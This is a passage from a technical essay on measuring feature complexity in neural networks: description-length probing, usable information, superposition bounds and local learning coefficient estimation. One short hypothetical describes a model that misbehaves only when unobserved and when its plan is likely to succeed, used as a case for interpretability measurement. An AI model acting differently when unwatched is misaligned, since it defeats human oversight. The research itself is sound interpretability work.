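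That last case resembles the one in the simplicity argument, because only inductive bias can determine which of the two features the model uses. The study also measures a feature's simplicity separately from how readily a model adopts it during training, which a test of that argument requires.

The separation is incomplete. Lovering and colleagues didn't freeze the model when they measured description length, so they were predicting the result of fine-tuning on two features together from the speed of fine-tuning on each one alone. This prediction is useful, but it comes close to defining a simple feature as one that fine-tuning learns quickly. They also note that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause, which would require changing it before fine-tuning and observing the outcome. Some of their code lengths are longer than the labels would be if sent without a model. The 398 kilobits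 above are for 200,000 examples with two possible labels, which would take only 200 kilobits to send directly. The codes were longer because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes. These code lengths can still rank features, but they are far from the shortest description.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the question to training by reward and, as its title states, found the same kind of preference. But a model may not use a feature just because it is easy to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured the description length of superficial cues, such as negation words, in models whose developers had tried to stop them from relying on those cues. According to its title, debiasing made the cues easier to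 extract.

*What they do when in doubt* (2020) tests bias more directly. The experimenter trains a network on examples that fit two rules, then continues the online code with new examples labelled by one rule, and separately with the same examples labelled by the other. For a classifier trained on pictures that fit both a colour rule and a shape rule, the new pictures would be ones on which the rules disagree. The network is biased towards the rule with the shorter code. But because this measures the bias, it can't also explain it.

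These features are all properties of the input, so they are concepts in the sense used for the coin-seeking agent. The correlations support the view that training favours concepts that are easy to extract. They don't show whether a goal that points to such a concept is also easy to acquire.

### Choices that affect the measurement

A researcher has to choose a layer, a kind of probe, a division into blocks and a baseline for the labels. Each can change the result.

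By description length, ELMo's layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2, at 96 kilobits against 115. Hewitt and Liang found the opposite by selectivity, with 26.0 points for layer 1 and 31.4 for layer 2. The two measures agree if one subtracts the code length for real labels from that for random labels, which gives 419 kilobits at layer 1 and 602 at layer 2. Random labels are harder to learn from layer 2, probably because individual words are harder to identify there. This raises layer 2's selectivity but doesn't affect its description length for real labels.

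Accuracy on random labels may therefore reflect the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, tests a method that uses the language model itself to answer questions about a sentence. The method scored 74% on random parts of speech. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the study's other tests showed the opposite.

The kind of probe matters most when the representation encodes a property nonlinearly. Suppose a property holds when exactly one of two independent binary activations is on. A linear probe can never get below 1 bit per label, while a probe with a small hidden layer soon gets close to zero. Voita and Titov found stable results across ten probe settings, but all ten had one or two hidden layers, with 50 to 1,000 units, so they don't compare linear probes with nonlinear ones.

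Block sizes determine how closely the code follows the probe's progress. In the worked example, starting with one block of 128 labels instead of two blocks of 64 would raise the total for A to 371.2 bits and leave B at 460.8. With two blocks of 512, both representations would have the same total, 614.4 bits. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount used at each step. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) updates its probe after every ten examples.

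Compression is misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. If 1% of the examples have a property, a probe that ignores the activations and always gives the property a probability of 1% needs only 0.08 bits per label. Its compression is about 12, far above that of A or B in the example. For rare properties, the right baseline is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using only their frequencies.

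### Rankings that change with dataset size

Description length can also rank representations differently depending on how many labels the researcher has. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical example. Each input is a string of d binary digits, and its label is 1 if a fixed, hidden subset of the digits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label. The other is the string itself, from which a suitable algorithm can work out the subset exactly after about d examples.

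With d = 100 and a noisy copy that is wrong 10% of the time, encoding the labels from the noisy copy takes about 0.47 bits per label, however many labels there are. Encoding them from the raw string takes about 1 bit per label for the first hundred or so labels and almost nothing afterwards. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter code until there are about 213 labels, after which the raw string does.

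Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with ELMo. Layer 0 had the shortest code for parts of speech with 461 labelled examples but the longest with 474,838, at about 92,400 nats compared with 52,600 for layer 1 and 65,500 for layer 2. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) They also compared three representations of handwritten digits, and the one that did best with 60 images did much worse than the best one with about 32,000.

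Their remedy is to fix a target loss ε in advance and measure what it takes to reach it. The surplus description length adds up only the loss above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss on new examples after training on i labels. A second measure, the ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels with which the probe reaches the target.

In the worked example with ε = 0.2, the surplus is 153.6 bits for A and 256 for B. Another 1,024 labels at 0.2 bits each would add 204.8 bits to both online codes and raise the compression to 3.64 for A and 3.08 for B, but would leave the surplus unchanged. Sample complexity is a coarser measure. At ε = 0.2, it is the same for both probes, which reach the target at the block that follows 512 labels. At ε = 0.3, A needs 256 labels and B needs 512.

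When there are too few labels to reach the target, the method gives only a lower bound, which is better than a premature ranking. On the full part-of-speech data with a target of 0.1 nats, the surplus was about 2,800 nats for layer 1, 7,100 for layer 2 and at least 40,900 for layer 0. The result depends on the probe, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge, and on the target ε.

### The objection that processing cannot add information

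Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether probing can reveal anything about a network at all. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on a sentence S can increase its information about a property T:

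I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

If the network gives every sentence different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. This is also true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues add that any probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is.

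Their own experiment shows why this view is incomplete. They compared multilingual BERT with fixed word vectors in eleven languages. BERT's activations also identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as a fixed vector does. Yet the estimated gain from using BERT was negative in six of the eleven languages, including a loss of 0.13 bits per word in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

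Description length is one such definition, and Voita and Titov offer it as their reply. Mutual information limits how few bits the sender can use to transmit the labels once the receiver has a good probe. The rest of the code length is the bits needed to get that probe, which can differ greatly between two representations with the same information. Whitney and colleagues compare a representation that is hard to read to an intercepted message in cipher, which contains the enemy's whole plan but is of little use to anyone who can't break the cipher.

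I think the reply succeeds, but it makes the measurement depend on a particular probe and training procedure, as it also does in later work on "usable information". The objection still rules out reading a short code as evidence that the network has added information about the property. The network has only put existing information into a form the probe can use, possibly through many layers of computation that the code length doesn't count.

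## Separating ease of readout from the cost of computing

A short description length doesn't show how much computation made a property readable. Readout complexity is how much data or probe capacity it takes to extract the property from a representation. The amount of computation is the number of parameters and steps the network uses to produce that representation from its input. Either can be low when the other is high.

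### The parity of 20 bits

Suppose a network receives 20 binary inputs, each an independent coin toss. Their parity is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. No single input correlates with the parity, so the best linear probe gives every input zero weight and assigns each answer a probability of one half. Encoding the labels with these probabilities takes 1 bit per label.

A network can compute the parity with one hidden layer. Let s be the number of inputs that equal 1. A common nonlinear step, ReLU(z), leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For k inputs,

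parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2 ReLU(s − k + 1).

With four inputs, three of them 1, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1. If all four are 1, it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. Each ReLU is one hidden unit. With 20 inputs, the hidden layer has 20 units, each with 20 weights and a threshold, for a total of 420 parameters. The final sum adds 20 more. The parity is then a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so a linear probe can read it without error along a single direction.

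| Where the probe reads | Parameters the network has used | Parameters the probe needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 0 | 440 |
| Hidden layer | 420 | 20 |
| Output unit | 440 | 1 |

The total hardly changes, but the probe's share falls from 440 parameters to 1. A researcher who measured only the probe would call the same property complex at the input and simple at the output. The figures are for this construction, and a deeper network may need fewer parameters.

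A linear probe can also miss a property that is easy to compute. For example, a network that monitors a freezer might store the temperature in one activation, h, as −1 when it is too cold, 0 when it is normal and 1 when it is too warm. If the two faults are equally common, h doesn't correlate with whether the temperature is abnormal, and a linear probe for abnormality learns nothing from h. A probe with two hidden units could detect abnormality, since ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) is 1 for either fault and 0 otherwise.

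*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. This technique performs calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The final answer is correct once decrypted, but without the key the intermediate values look like noise.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set of permitted predictors, V, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f gives a probability to every possible value of Y, either from an input X or from no input, written ∅. The definition compares the lowest average loss the set can reach in each case:

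H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The last line is the usable information, in bits. For the parity of 20 coin tosses, H_V(Y | ∅) is 1 bit. With linear probes, H_V(Y | X) is also 1 bit at the raw input, so the usable information is zero. At the hidden layer the loss can fall to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

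If V contains every possible function, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information, which is 1 bit in both places. The data-processing inequality, on which Pimentel and colleagues based their objection to probing, therefore holds when V is unrestricted but can fail when V is restricted.

Usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from the product. If V contains only efficient algorithms, the primes therefore carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes. Similarly, a network may easily compute a representation from quantities that a probe would find hard to recover from it.

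Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, provided that V isn't too rich. Usable information is defined using the best predictor in V, so it doesn't include the labels needed to find that predictor, whereas the online code does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* limits running time instead of the type of predictor. Among programs that finish within a time limit T, it selects the one that gives the shortest two-part code and measures structure as the length of that program.

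None of these definitions includes the computation the network used to produce X. One can estimate that computation by applying the same limited readout at every layer and seeing where the property becomes readable.

### Scoring features by where they become readable

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, did this for ResNet50, an image classifier, which they trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs to an accuracy of 78.9%. They extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer, about five times as many as the layer has neurons. For each feature z, they used linear probes to measure the usable information about z at each of n layers, on 20,000 images. The complexity score is

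K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_ℓ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z),

where f_ℓ(x) stands for the activations of layer ℓ. Take a network with ten layers and suppose that a perfect readout scores 1. A feature that scores 0.9 at every layer has K = 0.1. One that scores 0 at the first eight layers and 0.9 at the last two has K = 0.82, although a probe at the last layer reads both equally well.

Low-scoring features included sky, sea, lines and blurred backgrounds, and high-scoring ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. A ResNet adds each block's input to the output of the block's layers, so information can bypass those layers unchanged. After the third block, simple features mostly took this bypass, while the network built up complex features gradually through both the bypass and the layers.

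Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between K and the time it took for a feature to become readable. After the first pass through the training data, a feature's complexity had no clear relation to its importance (its average contribution to the classifier's decisions). After 90 passes, the most important features were mostly simple ones. This fits the claim that training favours simplicity, and the researchers measured simplicity separately from importance.

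The average complexity of the most important 1% of features fell during training, which Fel and colleagues interpret as the network learning shorter computations for them. But they extracted a new set of features after each pass, so the top 1% may not have been the same features each time. The average could have fallen because simpler features became important, even if no feature became simpler.

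K is a rough estimate of how much computation a feature takes. It relies on the assumption that each layer presents the feature in the best possible form for a linear probe. If a layer stores the feature nonlinearly, as in the freezer example, K is too high. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption clearly fails early in training. K also counts layers regardless of their width. The parity of 2 bits and the parity of 20 bits both become readable after one hidden layer, but with the construction above, the first takes 8 parameters and the second takes 440.

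### Features computed equally well but represented unequally

If activations closely reflected computation, two features that a network computes equally well and uses in the same way should be about equally prominent in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training small networks on 32 binary inputs. One output had to copy a single input, and another had to give the parity of four others. The trained networks computed both perfectly on new data.

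Lampinen and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the penultimate layer's activations each feature explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard feature about 5%. Both features controlled the output, since shifting the activations along either feature's direction reversed the network's answer for that feature on every test input without affecting the other answer. The hard feature needed a smaller shift.

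Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. When the networks learned parity, the hard feature, first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance. Another part arises because networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations. The gap disappeared when the networks learned the hard feature first and Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant inputs towards that feature.

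Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Some networks represented the harder feature more strongly. ResNets trained on pictures of single objects, for example, represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier and they learned it sooner.

A measure based only on activations can therefore give different results for the same computed function, depending on what the network learned first or how common the feature was. Methods that favour high variance are the most exposed:

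- Keeping only the two principal components of the activations, the directions with the most variance, preserved the easy feature perfectly. The hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.
- A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations with a small squared error, so it too may neglect a feature with little variance.
- By a standard measure of similarity, a network trained on both features looked very much like one trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from one trained on the hard feature.

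Low variance affects probes less, because a probe can use larger weights on a faint feature. A feature with a tenth of the variance needs weights about three times as large. But noise in the activations, or a variational code whose prior favors small weights, would still make the faint feature look more complex.

### Storing many features and computing many features

Networks appear to use many more features than they have neurons. They can do this through superposition, which gives each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. Interference between features stays small as long as only a few are active at once. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that superposition saves far more when storing features than when computing them. Its bounds for m′ features use O for "at most a constant multiple of" and Ω for "at least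 a constant multiple of".

| Task | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the features | As few as O(log m′) | – |
| Computing them, lower bound | Ω(√(m′ log m′)) | Ω(m′ log m′) |
| Computing them, by an explicit construction | O(√m′ · log m′) | O(m′ log² m′) |

A network with n neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n, but it can compute at most O(n²/log n) features.

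The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose one architecture can carry out any reordering of a million features, and its parameters alone determine which one. There are 1,000,000! reorderings, so almost all of them require parameters containing about log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or 18.5 million. A layer of n neurons has n² weights. If each weight stores one bit and all the weights are in a single layer, n must be at least about 4,300. Storing the same features takes a number of neurons proportional to log₂(1,000,000), which is about 20. Adler and Shavit prove a similar bound for networks that make some errors, and for networks that compute which pairs of features are active together.

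So we can infer very little from the width of a representation about the number of parameters that produced it. However, the bounds apply only to specific logical operations on features that are either on or off, with few on at once. They also concern the total number of parameters needed to compute many features, and that number can differ greatly from one feature to another. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network to detect pairs, but the network didn't approach the theoretical limits because its designers limited only the number of neurons and gave it plenty of parameters.

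The number of features a network can compute with also depends on how it stores its intermediate results. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two constructions. One keeps the features approximately linear from stage to stage and handles about d^(3/2) of them with d neurons. The other, Adler and Shavit's, applies a threshold after each stage and handles nearly d². Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 10,000 neurons the first handles about 1 million features and the second about 100 million.

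### When the readout does the computing

A more powerful probe would detect the freezer's fault, but it could also compute things the network never did. For example, an unrestricted probe applied directly to 20 raw input bits can compute the parity of any of their roughly one million subsets.

Intervening on the activations does not solve this problem by itself. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers learn an alignment map, a reversible function that separates the activations into parts that correspond to the algorithm's variables. They then replace one part with its value from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every network that performs a task passes this test for every algorithm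 for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can lead to every output, and the network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

They also trained such maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the models had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so that the next word is the recipient's name. With a complex enough map, the interventions succeeded almost every time, even in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, and the two smallest never learned it. In another task, which required comparing pairs of vectors, the interventions succeeded over 80% of the time in a small network with random weights.

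Some of the results help distinguish what the network computes from what the map computes. As the largest model trained, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, and a linear map's success followed the model's own performance fairly closely. The map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the map in exchange for accuracy.

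Using only linear maps reduces the danger but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Reporting a readout budget with a computation estimate

Since a researcher can move computation from the network to the probe, as the parity table shows, neither quantity means much alone. A measurement of a property's complexity should therefore include both:

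- The readout budget is the type of probe, its number of parameters and the number of labels it learned from.
- The computation estimate is the cost of producing the representation. It could be the first layer at which the property becomes readable within the budget, or the size of the smallest circuit that still computes it.

For parity, one might report "readable by a linear probe with 20 weights, after a hidden layer with 420 parameters". Running the same readout on a randomly initialised copy of the network, as Voita and Titov did with ELMo, helps show how much training contributed. Testing on unfamiliar cases, such as new names, helps reveal whether the readout has memorised its examples.

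Even with both figures, a researcher who can read out a goal concept learns little about how much computation a policy uses to act on it. In the coin-seeking agent, the readout budget would cover the probe that finds the coin's position, and the computation estimate would cover the layers that detect coins, but neither would cover the computation that chooses a route.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines probes with tests of behaviour, partly because an agent that never reaches its target may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. This combination helps to establish which goal an agent pursues, but does not show how many parameters the agent uses to pursue it.

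Ease of readout may leave out the complexity of how a policy combines concepts. Suppose a model misbehaves only when no one is watching and its plan is likely to succeed. If it has a million features, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so specifying the right pair takes about 39 bits unless the code favours some pairs over others. Specifying how the model acts on the combination takes more bits. A linear probe could read both concepts perfectly in a model that never combines them.

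## Estimating the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on a network's parameters and loss rather than its activations, so it needs no probe. It measures how precisely training had to set the parameters. A solution is simple if many nearby settings work almost as well as the one training found, and complex if almost any small change raises the loss. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can produce the same function.

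### The volume of nearly equally good parameters

Let w* be the solution that training reached, and let L(w) be the average loss on unlimited data with parameters w. Choose a tolerance ε and collect all the parameters near w* whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. Call the volume of this set V(ε). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in the law that V(ε) follows as ε approaches zero:

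V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m − 1).

Here c is a constant and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears. The coefficient is local because training rarely finds the best parameters overall, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out.

With a single parameter and a solution at w = 0, one can work out the exponent directly:

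| Loss | Values of w within the tolerance | V(ε) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | From −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | From −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. Dividing the tolerance by 16 makes the first interval four times narrower and the second twice as narrow, so specifying a good enough w takes 2 more bits in the first case and 1 more bit in the second. In general, each halving of a small tolerance adds λ bits.

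A model is regular if different parameters always give different functions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the solution. With d parameters, such a loss behaves like w₁² + … + w_d². The parameters within the tolerance then form a ball of radius ε^(1/2), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the LLC is λ = d/2, which depends only on the number of parameters.

Neural networks are usually not regular. Consider a two-layer network with one weight per layer, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to a²b². A pair of weights is within the tolerance if |ab| is below about ε^(1/2), so a can be large if b is tiny. Near the point where both weights are zero, the area of the region within the tolerance is proportional to ε^(1/2) times a logarithm, so λ is 1/2, while a regular model with two parameters has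 a λ of 1. With a third layer, λ would still be 1/2, compared with 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the general rule that λ is at most d/2 and often lower. For example, Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of about 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million parameters that classifies handwritten digits. A regular model of that size would have an LLC of about 930,000.

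### Why the Hessian is not enough

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A simple way to estimate λ is to use the Hessian to count the directions in which the loss curves at the solution, then multiply by 1/2. This works for regular models but fails for w⁴, whose second derivative, 12w², is zero at the solution, so the estimate is λ = 0. The estimate is also 0 for w⁶, where λ is 1/6, and for a²b² at the origin, where λ is 1/2. It is only a lower bound, because it assigns 0 both to directions in which the loss rises slowly and to directions in which it never rises.

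The Hessian also depends on the network's parameterization. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the function unchanged but alters the curvature. The LLC stays the same, because a smooth, reversible change of parameters can multiply V(ε) by at most a bounded factor, which affects c but not λ. Lau and colleagues rescaled a small network's layers over eight orders of magnitude and found that the LLC estimates did not change, although they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes to the rescaling by hand.

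One can also measure the local volume at a finite tolerance, expressed in bits as −log₂ of the fraction of a neighbourhood that V(ε) fills. Unlike λ, this measure includes the constant c. The losses w² and 100w² both have a λ of 1/2, but at any given tolerance the second allows an interval ten times narrower, which takes 3.3 more bits to specify. However, the result depends on the tolerance and changes when one rescales the parameters.

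### Simple for a particular architecture

A low LLC does not guarantee a short program. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 and the output

w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ simply returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the best value is w = 1, the loss near it is proportional to (1 − w)², and λ is 1/2. If the data come from f₂, the best value is w = 0, the loss is proportional to w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16. The lookup table has a far higher Kolmogorov complexity, but it is the simpler solution for this model. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived, since the weights of a real network define an algorithm instead of mixing two ready-made ones. They therefore think that the LLC may turn out to depend less on the architecture than the example suggests, but they don't claim to have shown it.

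Of Carlsmith's three senses of "simple", the LLC is closest to parameter simplicity. It can also become a measure of trivial simplicity, because it is a theorem that in Bayesian learning with enough data, solutions that fit equally well are more probable the lower their LLC. Lau and colleagues accept a critic's point that it would be a tautology to explain why networks learn simple functions by citing a bias towards low LLC. One would still have to show that the functions people consider simple have low LLCs.

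The theorem also does not cover ordinary training. According to *Math for AI safety*, the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. The evidence for SGD is indirect. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. The settings that gave higher accuracy on new images also gave lower LLC estimates, even though most of the networks reached zero training loss. This pattern would be expected if SGD had a similar bias, but it comes from only one architecture and one image dataset.

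### The estimator

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The estimator instead perturbs the parameters at random and records how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

L_n is the average loss on n examples. E is an average over parameters w drawn with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term in the exponent makes parameters with low loss more likely. With β = 1 and no second term, this would be a Bayesian posterior, which describes which parameters are plausible given the data. A smaller β tempers the posterior, spreading the samples more widely. The second term localizes the samples by pulling them towards w*, and γ sets the strength of the pull.

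The two one-parameter cases give a check by hand. Ignore the localization, treat L_n as the exact loss, and write t for nβ. The loss at the solution is zero, so λ̂ = t E[L(w)]. For the loss w², integration by parts gives

∫ exp(−tw²) dw = ∫ 2tw² exp(−tw²) dw.

Dividing both sides by the left-hand integral gives 1 = 2t E[w²], so λ̂ = t E[w²] = 1/2. For w⁴, the same step gives 1 = 4t E[w⁴], so λ̂ = 1/4. The estimator returns the right exponent in both cases for any t.

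Watanabe proved that the estimate is correct on average as n grows if β is set in proportion to 1/log n and the theory's assumptions hold. With 10,000 examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 1,086. The samples then typically lie 0.02 from the solution for w² and 0.10 for w⁴. The loss rises only half as much for w⁴, even though its samples are farther away. The proof does not cover the pull towards w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that a suitable γ leaves the coefficient unchanged, and their experiments are consistent with this.

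### Sampling with Langevin dynamics

To draw samples, researchers usually use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. The sampler starts at w* and repeats the update

w ← w − (h/2) [nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise.

L_B is the loss on a small random batch, and ∇L_B is its gradient. The noise is Gaussian with variance h, the step size. The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss, the noise moves them in random directions, and the γ term pulls them back towards the solution. If h is small and the chain of updates is long, the time the parameters spend in each region should be roughly proportional to the density above.

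The loss w² shows why h must be neither too small nor too large. Without localization and with exact gradients, each update multiplies w by 1 − hnβ and then adds noise. The table gives the expected estimate from the loss at step 1,000 with nβ = 1,086, where the correct value is 0.5.

| Step size h | Estimate at step 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1.09 |
| 0.002 | Grows without limit |

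With the smallest step, the chain hasn't moved far enough from the solution. With a step of 0.001, the chain has settled, but each update overshoots so much that the samples spread too widely. This second error is more dangerous because the loss looks steady and the estimate looks plausible.

### Running an estimate

A full measurement takes the following steps:

1. Choose a data set of n examples and set β to 1/log n.
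2. Choose γ. Lau and colleagues recommend a value between 1 and 10.
3. Try several step sizes on a short run.
4. Start several chains at w* with different random noise, and record the loss at every step.
5. Plot the loss of each chain and discard the part before it levels off. In their tests on linear networks, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of the steps.
6. Put the average of the remaining losses into the formula, and report the spread between chains.
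7. Repeat the measurement on networks trained from other random seeds, with the same settings.

The size of nβ determines the scale at which the chain explores the loss. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w². The quadratic term dominates very close to zero, so the true λ is 1/2. But with 10,000 examples, the samples spread far enough from zero for the quartic term to dominate, and the estimate is 0.26. Raising the estimate to 0.49 would take about two billion examples. No plot of the loss shows this error, and the only sign of it is that the estimate changes with n. A larger nβ also makes the gradient term stronger, which requires smaller steps and longer chains.

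If γ is too high, the samples stay so close to w* that they no longer reflect the shape of the loss. With 10,000 examples and γ = 100, the estimate for w² falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, but the estimate for w⁴ falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Too high a γ can therefore distort the comparison between two solutions as well as each estimate. Repeating the measurement with a different γ helps reveal the problem.

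If γ is too low, the chain may wander to a point with lower loss than w*, and the estimate may be negative. This also happens when w* isn't a minimum. Suppose training on the loss w² stopped at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.01. The chain soon moves near zero, where the loss averages 0.0005, and the estimate is about −10. A negative estimate is clearly wrong, but a network only slightly off its minimum may give a positive estimate that is too low.

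A poorly chosen step size or number of steps shows up mainly in the plots. If the loss is still rising at the end, even slowly, the chain is too short or the step too small, and the estimate is too low. Sudden spikes or numerical overflow indicate that the step is too large. Lau and colleagues also compute the probability that an exact sampler would accept each step, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average indicates numerical error and means the step should be smaller, though they advise the opposite in writing, apparently by mistake.

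Settings that work for one network often fail for another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) estimated the LLC of a small network at 116.7 ± 2.2 after calibrating over a grid of 25 settings, and at 157 ± 57 with settings fixed in advance. R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1, was 0.99 for the calibrated chains and 1.30 for the others. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes that differed by a factor of 300 across five experiments.

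This makes networks difficult to compare, because differences between estimates may come from the settings if each network has its own, while shared settings may suit some networks better than others. For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues calibrated once for each set of comparisons and then kept the settings fixed. They removed by hand some chains that diverged or gave negative estimates. They report that this was rare, but anyone comparing two goals should state how many chains they excluded and why.

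### Checks against known answers

The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. Their loss has the same kind of degeneracy as a²b², which is the loss of the smallest example. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any size.

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) compared SGLD estimates with this formula for randomly generated networks with up to 100 million parameters. The estimates were close to the predicted values at every scale. Lau and colleagues report similar accuracy for solutions found by SGD, which is closer to normal use.

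However, the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, and a randomly chosen solution may have a higher one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, therefore compared five samplers on generated solutions whose individual coefficients they could calculate exactly. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. In the larger networks, many of its chains diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages.

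Samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter did better in large networks. They worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked two networks correctly by LLC. But they overestimated the coefficient at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which connects the LLC to how coarsely one can round a network's parameters, uses an adaptive sampler on transformers.

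Even a perfect score on linear networks would not show that the estimator works for losses that are flatter than a quadratic near the solution, such as w⁴. In linear networks, λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that in other models this number is only an upper bound. For w⁴, one direction leads away from the solution, but λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Exact methods for models other than linear networks are still limited to very small cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that works for any polynomial loss with two parameters.

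Tests on nonlinear networks are weaker. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the whole data set at every step. The results were almost identical for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Using small batches therefore did no harm in that network, but both samplers could share other errors.

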